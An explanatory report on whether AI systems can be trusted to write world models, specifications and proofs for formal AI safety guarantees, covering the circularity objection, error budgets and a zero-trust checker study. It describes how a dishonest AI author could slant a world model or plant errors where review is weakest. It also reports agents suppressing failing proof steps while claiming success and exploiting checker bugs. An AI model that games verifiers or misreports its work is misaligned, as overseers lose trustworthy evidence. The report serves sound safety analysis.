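# Can an AI be trusted to write its own safety proof? The circularity objection and the replies to it

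## What the AI is asked to write and what the proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine behaves as a written description requires. Chip makers use it routinely, and several groups of AI researchers want to extend it to advanced AI. For example, before an AI system ran a power grid, its developers would have to produce a proof that its actions keep the grid within agreed limits. Proofs on that scale take a great deal of skilled labour, so the researchers plan to have AI write much of them. Critics call this circular, because relying on what an AI has written seems to presuppose that the AI is *aligned*, meaning that its goals fit what its developers and users intend.

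Whether the critics are right depends on which documents the AI writes and what a finished proof establishes. In this report, the *author* is the AI system that writes any of these documents. The author need not be the system being proved safe, since one AI could write a safety proof for another AI or for an ordinary pump controller.

### The three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its fullest general statement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the weakness of testing, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Tests sample the situations a system may meet, whereas a proof covers every situation that satisfies its premises. Their scheme has three parts.

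The *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. This guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right value as computing time grows. Its strongest form is a *proof certificate*, a proof written so that a program called the *proof checker* can check every step and accept or reject it.

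Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's outputs to its inputs. It could show that a controller opens a drain whenever its gauge reads 90, but not that the tank never overflows, since that depends on how fast water comes in. AI training often maximises a reward, but Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that no pressure remains to go further.

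### A worked example: the tank

A tank holds 100 units of water. If the level is 90 or more at the start of a minute, a controller drains 2.5 units during that minute; otherwise it drains nothing.

The world model's only rule is that each minute's level is the previous minute's level, plus an inflow of between 0 and 2 units, minus whatever the controller drained. The safety specification is that a level starting below 92 never reaches 92.

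The proof looks at a single minute. Let x be the level when the minute starts, and suppose x is below 92.

- If x < 90, the drain stays shut and at most 2 units come in. The next level is at most x + 2, which is below 92.
- If 90 ≤ x < 92, the controller removes 2.5 units and at most 2 come in. The next level is at most x − 0.5, which is below 91.5.

Either way the next level is below 92, and the same argument applies to every later minute. So a level that starts below 92 stays below 92 for as long as the tank runs. Proofs of this kind use an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step.

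Even here, the plain-English reading is slightly too strong. The world model moves in one-minute steps and doesn't specify when within each minute the water arrives. If 2 units arrived just before the drain opened, they could briefly raise the level from 91.9 to 93.9. So "never reaches 92" means only that the level is below 92 at every minute mark. The water still can't reach the brim, because at most 2 units arrive each minute and the level therefore can't pass 94.

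Dalrymple and colleagues also put their scheme in mathematical form, which can be applied to the tank. A policy π is a rule that turns past observations and actions into the next action. For the tank, π is the drain rule. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. For a level x and a drained amount a (0 or 2.5), the tank's m returns every distribution over levels between x − a and x − a + 2. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the tank, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability that m permits of a tank starting below 92 being at 92 or more at some later minute mark. A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. For the tank, that set contains only 0, and ψ(π, m) = 0 by the argument above.

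The function m returns a set rather than a single distribution because whoever wrote it claimed to know the limits of the inflow but made no claim about the odds within them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people, whom nobody can model both legibly and precisely. The world model would list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for all of them.

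### What "relative to the world model" means

The tank theorem is conditional. If the inflow stays between 0 and 2 units a minute, the level stays below 92. Suppose a storm brings 3 units a minute when the level is at 91. The controller drains 2.5 units a minute, so the tank gains half a unit a minute, reaches 92 after two minutes and overflows sixteen minutes later. The proof is still correct, because it covers only tanks whose inflow stays within the limit.

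Uncertainty about the world model can be included in the guarantee as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If there is one chance in 10,000 each minute that the inflow exceeds 2 units, the guaranteed probability of safety over a day of 1,440 minutes is only about 0.87. Somebody has to estimate the one-in-10,000 figure from rainfall records and knowledge of the pipes, because the proof doesn't supply it.

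The guarantee can hold in reality even if the world model is not exact. If the true inflow always lies between 0.3 and 1.4 units, the model's range of 0 to 2 is wider than necessary, but the conclusion still holds for the real tank. A model that allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly more, is called a *sound over-approximation*. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for one wherever it is feasible. But a model that allows for too much can make the theorem fail. If the permitted inflow went up to 2.2 units, for example, a level of 89.9 could rise to 92.1 in one minute. The engineers would then have to settle for a weaker limit, such as 93, or change the controller.

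A second restriction is that a specification can refer only to things in the world model. The tank's world model contains a level, an inflow and a drain, so no specification written in its terms can forbid flooding a neighbour's cellar with the drained water. For this reason Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. But the specification then determines what the model must cover, and if the specification mentions only the level, a model of the tank alone meets the requirement.

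### Why the work would go to AI

The tank proof takes a few lines because one number describes the whole tank. Proofs about real software take far more work. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) whose builders produced the code together with formal proofs about it, an effort they call "gargantuan". In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. The results still seem worth having, since Ammann reports that in a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

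World models also take labour to build. Engineers have built them by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. Where a system deals with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model entirely by hand. Specifications for such systems are harder to write too. A simple specification can be a numerical limit, such as "below 92", but an AI with wide powers would need something like a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have brought about a better one. To use this definition, somebody must put a value on every outcome and choose the default, which they describe as "to put it mildly, a challenge" in a complex world model.

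Recent progress in AI makes handing this work to AI look both possible and urgent. Ammann points to a test in which Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She says AI is producing software faster than people can check it, and she wants AI to do much of the checking too.

Proof is also unusually well suited to delegation. Tegmark and Omohundro describe it as a search problem in which the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking any one candidate is quick. For MetaMath, a widely used proof language, a 300-line program can do the checking. No comparable program can check a world model or a specification, for example by confirming that a storm will bring at most 2 units a minute.

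### Who writes which part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5, and the AI's share of the work varies with the level. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. At level 1 a trained simulator serves as the world model, and nobody can read its contents. At level 2 a machine-learning system generates causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models scientists have already made. Level 3 may also use machine-generated models, but human experts audit them in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. At level 5 nobody writes a model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. If a language model writes the world model as a readable program, Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to fall at level 2, 3 or possibly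 4, depending largely on how thoroughly people audit it.

The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. People write the specification by hand at level 3, for a few limited properties, and at level 6, for comprehensive ones. In between, AI does more. At level 4 the top-level logic is explicit, but neural networks decide which physical situations count as instances of a human concept. At level 5 AI assembles the whole specification out of parts that people have audited. (At level 2 the specification is ordinary prose and a black-box AI interprets it; level 7 would encode everything that people might want.)

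An AI-written specification with human auditing ranks above a modest one that people wrote themselves because both scales measure how much safety an approach would give *if successfully implemented*. They do not measure how likely the implementation is to succeed when the author is careless or dishonest, so a high level is not evidence of trustworthiness.

Other proposals divide the work between humans and AI differently. Tegmark and Omohundro split the production of verified code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may do all of these except writing the specification, which they want humans to do with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. AI may not write the proof checker. None of the four steps is building a world model, though Tegmark and Omohundro do call for formal models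 of hardware and of what an attacker can do.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the ARIA programme's original plan, gave AI a much larger role. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models then available, would build the world model, define the specifications on top of it and search for the proofs. Teams of people would have to audit the mathematical models, since everything else would depend on them. Dalrymple's earlier sketch, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under his online name, davidad, had already reduced the human part of modelling to something like reviewing code. He has since marked that draft as largely outdated.

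| Proposal | World model | Safety specification | Proof | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | No separate step | People, with AI help | AI | Not AI |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | People, or AI with human audit | People, or AI with human audit | AI could do much of the labour | A few hundred lines of human-written code |
| Dalrymple | AI, under human experts, with human audit | AI, building on the world model | AI | A program with its own formal proof |
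| Ammann | People and AI together | People and AI together, with human audit | AI agents in large numbers | Small and trusted |

In every row, AI does much or all of the proving, but it is never solely responsible for the proof checker. The proposals differ over the two middle documents, and the guarantee depends mostly on these. Ammann writes that as proving scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. For the tank, it includes the inflow limit of 2 units, the accuracy of the gauge and the judgement that 92 is the right number to worry about.

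ARIA has also changed its mind about what kind of AI would do the writing. The original programme set aside £18 million for adapting AI models to this work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive by default in ordinary frontier models, and the agency moved the money into tools for those models to use. The AI that does the writing would then probably be a general-purpose system that a company had trained for many other purposes. Ammann's plan assumes that such systems can speed up the work "without needing to be blindly trusted", but lists as an open question how much of the gain depends on their being aligned and reliable.

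## The circularity charge and the premise each reply denies

Critics of these plans answer the question Ammann leaves open by arguing that all of the gain depends on the AI being aligned. Their argument has four premises.

1. The guarantee holds in reality only if the world model and the safety specification are right.
2. An AI writes the world model and the specification.
3. People cannot tell whether these are right without trusting the AI that wrote them.
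4. Trusting an AI with this task means assuming that it is aligned.

The critics conclude that the guarantee presupposes that the AI is aligned. Developers want a guarantee because they can't be sure of this, so if the critics are right, the proof gives them no assurance they didn't already have.

Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong. Whether the tank overflows depends on the rain and the drain, whatever the motives of the author who wrote down the inflow limit. A dishonest AI may even model a tank accurately, because it has nothing to gain from a false model. But if the premises are true, anybody's reason for believing the guarantee does depend on the author.

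Accepting a safety proof on the word of the AI that wrote it is circular when the proof is about the AI itself, because people have assumed what they wanted to show. If the proof is about a pump controller, the result is a regress instead, because the question moves from the controller to the AI. This is arguably a worse position, since the AI is much harder to understand than the pump.

### A slanted model of the tank

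Suppose the author knows from rainfall records that storms bring 4 units of water a minute, but writes 2 in the world model. The proof doesn't change, and the proof checker accepts it because every step follows from the inflow limit in the model.

Then a steady storm arrives when the level is at 90. Each minute 4 units flow in and 2.5 flow out, so the level rises by 1.5. It passes the proven limit of 92 during the second minute and reaches 99 after six minutes, and the water overflows 40 seconds later.

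If 4 units can come in every minute and at most 2.5 can go out, the level can rise for as long as the storm lasts. An honest author would have had no proof to offer, because no limit is provable for this controller, and the engineers would have to fit a bigger drain. An author told to deliver a proof therefore has a reason to write 2 instead of 4, whether or not it wants a flood. If its training rewarded it each time the checker accepted a proof, and nobody penalised optimistic assumptions, it could learn to make them.

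### Dishonest, mistaken, or blind to the harm

Critics don't always say what they think is wrong with the author, and there are at least three possibilities.

The author may be dishonest, as in the example above. Only here does the charge concern the author's goals.

The author may be honest but mistaken. Suppose it takes its limit from hourly rainfall averages. If 4 units a minute fall for twenty minutes and 1 unit a minute falls for the other forty, the hour averages exactly 2, so the records appear to support the limit, but the tank still overflows in the seventh minute of the downpour. This is a mistake of competence, and an aligned author can make it as easily as a misaligned one.

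Or the author may get the inflow right but not understand what people would count as harm, and so protect the tank without mentioning the neighbour's cellar, where the drained water goes. This too is a failure of competence, since an AI could want to do what people intend and still not know that they care about the cellar. But while a wrong inflow limit can be corrected with a rain gauge, only people can say what they count as harm.

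The size of the task matters most for the mistaken author. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that AI is likely to help with proving, but argues that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. For example, he thinks a safety proof for a machine that synthesises DNA would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell of 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson argues that an AI that merely matched human experts would face problems that have already taken millions of hours of expert work, and that a much more capable AI would come too late to help with the threats that worry people now. AI has become far better at writing software since he wrote, so his forecast about timing looks less secure, but his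 claim that modelling is the bottleneck doesn't depend on that forecast.

One reader replied beneath Dickson's essay that the proposals address narrower questions than he supposes. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A narrower question requires much less competence in modelling, but it also leaves more out, because a list of known pathogens doesn't include new ones.

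So the fourth premise is wrong as it stands. People who rely on the inflow figure need its author to be honest and competent about inflow. An AI with thoroughly bad goals might be both, and an aligned AI might misread the records. A better premise would be that relying on *unchecked* work means assuming its author was honest and competent at that task.

This correction helps developers less than they might hope. They would still have to establish that an advanced AI is honest about the task, and the obvious way to do that is testing. But Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests struggle to rule out a system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. They direct this argument at developers who rely on testing to show that a powerful AI is safe, but it applies equally to testing whether an AI is an honest author. Anyone who prefers proofs to tests for this reason should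 expect honesty about world models to be nearly as hard to establish as alignment in general, at least for a capable, general-purpose AI.

### Who has made the charge

Hardly anyone has set out all four premises in one place. The charge appears mostly in comments under forum posts, and the longer critiques each argue for part of it.

An early version of the circularity charge appeared in the discussion under Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture sketch. A commenter who was summarising part of the plan, without defending it, raised two seemingly obvious difficulties. Finding a policy that satisfies the theorem is essentially the task of building and aligning an advanced AI, and an AI able to find such a policy would also tend to exploit any weakness in the theorem.

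In 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained the plan more fully in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. In their account, language models approaching human-level general ability write a world model that combines most of science from quantum chemistry upwards, and people verify it line by line.

One commenter under their post, who had years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, doubted that people could follow such a model at the level of detail it would need. Simulating even a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. If an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far beyond human ability, designed a machine that relied on some subtle quantum effect, people would need simulations at least that fine to understand it. "We need ASI to interpret what ASI is doing," the commenter wrote. This is the third premise, that people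 can't judge the work without trusting an AI.

One reply suggested that the AI could give people recipes for experiments, with predictions of their effects, to run under heavy security. But this depended on the AI being aligned by that stage, in which case "it shouldn't straight up lie". This defence includes the fourth premise.

Another commenter said that the plan aims at safety rather than alignment, so the AI inside it "may be fully unaligned". This AI can only propose policies within the world model, and formal checks then accept or reject them. That is a good answer for the policy-finding AI, but it doesn't cover the AI that writes the world model, because the formal checks assume that model is correct. Some of the disagreement in these threads comes from treating the two jobs as one.

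Critics outside the comment threads have concentrated on the first premise. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing tool Hypothesis, argued that a developer who offers a world model, a specification and a verifier hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer must still convince people that the world model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. His objection would be just as strong if a careful human team had written the model. But moving the problem can still help, because nobody can tell by reading a neural network whether it will ever flood the town, whereas a hydrologist can dispute the claim "at most 2 units a minute".

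Ammann, a supporter of Guaranteed Safe AI, concedes the most important point, that nobody should fully automate world modelling. In her 2025 essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she answers the objection that AI won't help soon enough by pointing to AI assistants for writing formal models. But she warns that full automation would expose people to errors from mistakes or from misalignment, including scheming (an AI pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others). She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and models that ideally remain open to a full human audit.

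Ammann more or less accepts the charge for a fully automated author. She replies by denying the second premise, that an AI writes the world model. The strength of this reply depends on how much the human experts do. If they settle the structure of the model and check the routine parts that the AI fills in, the premise is false. If the AI drafts 100,000 lines and the experts approve them after sampling a few hundred, the AI is effectively the author, and everything depends on whether the experts could have noticed a bad line. Kolly and Segerie give a reason for concern about this. The plan they describe expresses uncertainty in infra-Bayesianism, a specialised branch of mathematics, and they report the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood her central writings on it.

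### The same charge against AI alignment research

People have made the same charge against the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. OpenAI had such a plan when Kolly and Segerie wrote. The argument is almost the same, with an "alignment method" in place of the world model and the specification. The method must be right, an AI devises it, and people can't tell whether it is right without trusting that AI.

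Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, defends a strong form of the third premise in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He claims that no output of an advanced AI is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world once they have checked it. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that the research is hard to evaluate and that scheming AI systems might sabotage it, but thinks there is a real chance of success. He expects experimental work to be easier for people to evaluate than conceptual work, and progress on the first to help with the second.

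Kolly and Segerie write that OpenAI's plan leaves future AI to find a solution, whereas Dalrymple's specifies the solution and uses AI to build it. They also see much in common between the plans, since Dalrymple's needs very capable models to write the world model. They think getting AI to help with alignment research is more attainable.

The main difference relevant to the circularity charge is in the outputs. People have to judge every part of a proposed alignment method, which may include an argument, an experiment and a piece of code. The guaranteed-safety plans separate out one large part, the proof, which a small program can check however hard it was to find. So Yudkowsky's claim is false of proofs taken alone. He could answer that a proof is never useful alone, because its value depends on the world model and the specification that come with it. The disagreement is then about whether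 those two documents can stay small and clear enough for people to judge when the system they describe is powerful enough to matter. They obviously can for the tank, but nobody knows whether they can for a model of most of science.

### The error budget

Under the four premises, a world model or specification is either right or wrong, but people usually have some degree of confidence in it. An *error budget* lists the ways a guarantee can fail and adds up the upper limits on their probabilities.

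The budget follows from asking how harm could occur, even though the checker accepted a proof, while a system runs for a fixed period.

- If the system kept to the specification throughout, the specification omitted this harm. Let *s* be the probability of that.
- If the system broke the specification, reality may at some point have done something that the world model does not allow. The model was then unsound. Let *m* be the probability of that.
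- If the system broke the specification while reality stayed within the world model, the theorem may have been false, and the proof checker accepted a faulty proof. Let *f* be the probability of that.
- If none of these happened, the theorem was true, the model was sound, and the violation was one that the theorem permits. A theorem may state, for example, that violations have a probability of at most one in a million. Let *v* be that limit.

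Every harm falls under at least one of these headings, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So:

**P(harm) ≤ f + m + s + v**

This holds even if the failures tend to occur together, which is useful here because a single dishonest author could arrange for several things to go wrong at once. However, the sum may overstate the risk, since it counts some outcomes twice.

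For the tank, *v* is 0. If the inflow again has one chance in 10,000 each minute of exceeding 2 units, *m* is about 0.134 over a day. Dalrymple and colleagues' rule for an uncertain world model covers only *m*. Suppose also, using invented figures, that engineers put *f* at one in a million and *s*, the chance of harm that the specification ignores, at 0.02. The probability of harm is then at most about 0.154. A perfect proof checker would lower this limit by one in a million, while better rainfall data or a bigger drain could remove most of it.

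Real projects can have similar risk budgets. Dickson describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis two kinds of software failure account for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification removed that share, 80% of the risk would remain, and on these figures about 40% of missions would still fail.

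Reducing one term can increase another. Narrowing the DNA synthesiser's specification to a list of known pathogens lowers *m*, because an adequate world model becomes much easier to write, but every pathogen missing from the list adds to *s*.

The terms in the budget are harder to estimate than to add up. Rainfall records give some basis for *m*, but there is no comparable record for *s*, because nobody tracks how often specifications of harm leave something out. If the author is dishonest, even the rainfall records may be misleading, because the author chose the assumptions and could have chosen ones that fail only when it matters.

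### Where a dishonest author puts the error

An honest author's mistakes tend to fall where the work is difficult, but a dishonest author can put an error where reviewers are least likely to find it.

Suppose the work contains exactly one serious error, and reviewers would catch an error in part *i* with probability *dᵢ*. If an author who errs by accident leaves the error in part *i* with probability *wᵢ*, the chance that it escapes is the weighted average Σ *wᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*). A dishonest author who knows the reviewers' habits puts the error in the part with the lowest *dᵢ*, so the chance that it escapes is 1 − min *dᵢ*.

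Suppose, using invented figures, that the proof checker catches 999,999 of every million bad proofs, auditors catch 90% of errors in the world model, and reviewers catch 60% of errors in the specification. If a mistaken author is equally likely to make an error in each part, the error has a probability of about 0.17 of escaping detection. A dishonest author puts the error in the specification, where that probability is 0.4. If the developers then improve the world-model audit to catch 99% of errors, the probability falls to about 0.14 for the mistaken author but stays at 0.4 for the dishonest one.

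Spending money on the strongest check does nothing to stop a dishonest author who can exploit the weakest one. Developers would do better to spend it on the weakest check until another becomes weaker. This assumes the author knows which check is weakest, but that is easy to learn. Supporters and critics of these proposals agree in print that people can check proofs mechanically and have no such method for world models or specifications.

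The calculation assumes that the author will plant an error however likely it is to be caught. But an author with a lot to lose from being caught, for instance because the developers would retrain it, might do honest work unless it had a good chance of escaping detection. So strengthening the weakest check may deter planted errors as well as catch them. How much this would deter an AI depends on what the AI wants, which the developers don't know.

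An honest mistake in a specification can act like a planted error if the system under the proof is a strong optimiser. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks what people care about in ordinary conditions may stop doing so when a system pushes hard on it. If the specification forbids a proxy for harm, a capable system looking for the most effective permitted action may find one that causes harm without triggering the proxy. The specification's author meant no deception, but the system has exploited the gap as thoroughly as a dishonest author would have. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that specifications for such systems may have to be highly accurate.

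### The premise each reply denies

Supporters have several replies, which are easiest to compare by the premise each one denies and what people must trust instead.

| Reply | Premise it denies | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A small program checks the proof | That people cannot judge the work without trusting its author (for the proof only) | The proof checker, and that the theorem says what people think it says |
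| People test the world model and widen its limits | That people cannot judge the work without trusting its author (for the world model) | That the tests cover the conditions that matter |
| A weaker or narrower AI is the author | That trusting the author means assuming an advanced AI is aligned | That the weaker system is unable or unlikely to deceive |
| Several independent builders write models, and people compare them | That people cannot judge the work without trusting its author | That the builders do not all make the same mistake |
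| People read, test and formally approve the specification | That the AI is the real author | That the people understand what they approve |

One of these replies, *bootstrapping*, uses a weaker system that people already trust to build or check the work of a stronger one, step by step. Another, *ratification*, has people formally approve a specification after they have read and tested it. Dalrymple relies on ratification in the discussion under Kolly and Segerie's post. He says that several people should understand, review and sign off the formal statements of what the system must not do, though he is happy for AI to help draft them.

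No reply in the table denies the first premise outright, because a guarantee about the real tank requires the model to fit that tank. Widening the limits into a sound over-approximation makes the premise easier to satisfy but requires a bigger drain.

The replies also address different failings in the author. The proof checker rejects a faulty proof whether the author was lying or careless. Independent builders help most with ordinary mistakes, and they help with dishonesty only if they are not all dishonest in the same way. When builders make the same mistake more often than chance would predict, this is called *correlated failure*. Testing the world model or comparing several versions of it does little to catch a harm that no author thought to include, so catching it is left mainly to the people who approve the specification.

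Dalrymple and colleagues have one more answer, which denies none of the premises. They respond to critics who doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to someone who prefers testing, since a tester also assumes that the test conditions resemble real ones, but it is weaker against the circularity charge. Writing an assumption down helps only if someone other than its author can judge it, and a reviewer with no rainfall records can't tell that "at most 2 units a minute" is false.

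Critics can also argue that an AI trustworthy enough to write the proof would make the proof unnecessary. One commenter on Ammann's essay complained that most of the plan doesn't work without AI systems "so good that the plan would be wholly irrelevant". But the commenter thought enough of it could be salvaged to be useful, particularly for securing software, where the proof provides more of the assurance than it does for a physical system such as a tank in the rain.

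## Checking the proof without trusting its author

The strongest reply to the circularity charge is that checking a finished proof is mechanical, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. This holds even if an AI needed a very long search to find it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can validate such proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them" (an AGI is an AI that matches people at almost every kind of work). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

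### Finding a proof and checking one

A very small certificate shows why checking is so much easier than finding. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a study from the German security company secunet, gives an example with four conditions on x and y, each of which is either true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y meets all four. The certificate for this adds two lines:

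5. x is true (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the proof checker supposes that x is false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true, and condition 2 fails. To check line 6, it supposes that x is true. Condition 3 then forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only follows the references on each line and never searches. With two variables it could have tried all four combinations, but with 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰. The author does the hard part, which is finding a short proof that avoids trying them all.

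The tank's safety is a claim of the same kind. A *solver*, a program that looks for values meeting a list of conditions, could search for a level below 92 and an inflow of at most 2 units that bring the level to 92 or more. Anyone could check such a pair by arithmetic, but if the solver reports that none exists, people have nothing to inspect, so they need a certificate.

Suppose the engineers have set the inflow limit at the true figure of 4, and a dishonest author still wants the proof to pass. Starting from 91, the level can rise to 92.5 in a minute, so the theorem is false. Any certificate the author submits must contain at least one invalid line, and a correct checker will reject it.

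The checker can also be small enough for people to read. The 300-line program for MetaMath can check any proof in standard set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics, and its running time is proportional to the proof's length. The proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Philipp's checkers processed certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

People can therefore judge an AI's proof without trusting the AI. But the critics' third premise is about the world model and the safety specification, and a proof checker does not refute it there. The checker accepts the tank proof whether the inflow limit of 2 is true or invented. In the error budget, checking reduces *f*, the probability that the checker accepted a faulty proof, but does not change *m* or *s*.

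### From the statement to the verdict

The people judging a proof should settle the statement to be proved before the author begins work. The statement consists of the world model, the specification and a description of the system. They should keep a copy that the author can't change, and the checker should read that copy.

Philipp found a case where this matters in Sundance, a new solver that writes certificates. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. Given a problem that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed x = 2, it answered that no value of x worked and supplied a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. One of Philipp's checkers accepted the proof, which was valid but for the wrong problem. In the same way, an author could prove the tank safe for inflows of at most 1 unit and supply a valid but useless certificate.

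The next step is to run the checker on a machine the author doesn't control, because the author's report that the proof passed isn't evidence. A rejection doesn't show that the claim is false, because the checker may fail to verify a valid step.

If the certificate proves only an upper limit on the probability of a violation, a program can check it like any other proof. But to rely on an estimate from a million simulated days, people must rerun the simulation or trust whoever ran it.

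Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found three existing checkers that accept "proofs" of false claims. One accepts a final contradiction that cites no earlier lines. Another treats a condition that is always true as evidence. The third, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so it takes 010 to mean 8 and finds a contradiction between two unrelated conditions.

These bugs qualify Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. No system can prove a falsehood, but a system may get a faulty checker to accept one. An honest author would rarely trigger such a bug by accident, but a dishonest one could search for it, so the value of *f* depends on the author as well as the checker. A value like one in a million might be reasonable for accidental errors but far too low for an author that has found a bug.

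After the check, people should list everything they are trusting when they accept the verdict. For MetaMath, that includes the 300-line checker, the Python system that runs it, the operating system and the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro say the security of their whole scheme depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they want it to have sensors that detect tampering.

The last check is for unproved assumptions. Most proof tools let an author mark a difficult step as assumed, which is useful while drafting. But the tool may then accept a finished proof whose hardest step is missing.

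AI systems have passed verifiers in this way. Philipp cites two examples. A coding agent used an assumption to suppress the failing parts of a proof and still reported success, and the model in an academic project, AlphaVerus, learned to do much the same. The developers of another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe. An agent could also weaken the specification until the proof became trivial, or change the tests.

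Assumptions can also undermine a proof by contradicting each other. If the tank's world model required an inflow of at least 3 units and at most 2, no inflow would qualify. Every claim about all permitted inflows would then be true, including the claim that the tank never overflows. One test is to check that the model permits the rainfall measured in an ordinary minute.

### The zero-trust study

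In his study, Philipp tries to carry out all of these steps with AI doing nearly all the work. He starts from a weakness of Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. Verus translates a program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3, and accepts the program if z3 reports that no counterexample exists, without checking a proof. Researchers have found dozens of bugs in z3 that can make it report this wrongly, and an AI agent rewarded for passing Verus has a reason to look for more.

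Network engineers use "zero trust" for systems that check every request, even one from inside their own network. Philipp applied the idea to verification by assuming that any agent or solver might be wrong or cheat. His agents, nearly all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for a new set of proof checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but not the code or the proofs.

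For each type of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification, a reference checker, and a proof that a claim is true whenever this checker accepts a certificate for it. They did this in Isabelle, an established proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every theorem. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. All but one type of certificate therefore has two checkers, and a false certificate would have to pass both.

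After review, the specifications were *frozen*, meaning that software blocked the agents that had to meet them from making changes. A separate agent reran all the tests from a clean copy, because Philipp doesn't count an agent's evidence about its own work. Every result comes with a manifest of what people must still trust.

This design is itself circular, because Verus relied on z3 to verify the fast checkers, which exist because z3 may be wrong. Philipp therefore had z3 write a certificate for every answer it gave during that verification. The fast checkers accepted these certificates, but they could not remove the circularity by approving certificates for their own correctness. Checkers built in Isabelle, which don't depend on Verus or z3, accepted the certificates too. The argument therefore ultimately rests on Isabelle's kernel, which the agents did not write.

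The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. Certification took about as long as the original verification. But 3,533 of the queries came from the three fast checkers themselves, and the rest came from 17 small examples. Philipp says the result doesn't predict coverage for other software.

He also tested clingo, a solver for planning and configuration problems, which can report that a problem has no solution or that a solution is the best possible. Of the 15,693 runs that should have produced a proof, 15,662 produced one that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

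The project also found defects in five solvers, including z3, Sundance and clasp, the search engine inside clingo. Clasp reported no solution to a problem that had two, and called a solution to another problem optimal when a better one existed. Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for computer arithmetic, also reported that solvable problems had no solution. Philipp found no case in which these defects made his own checkers accept a false claim.

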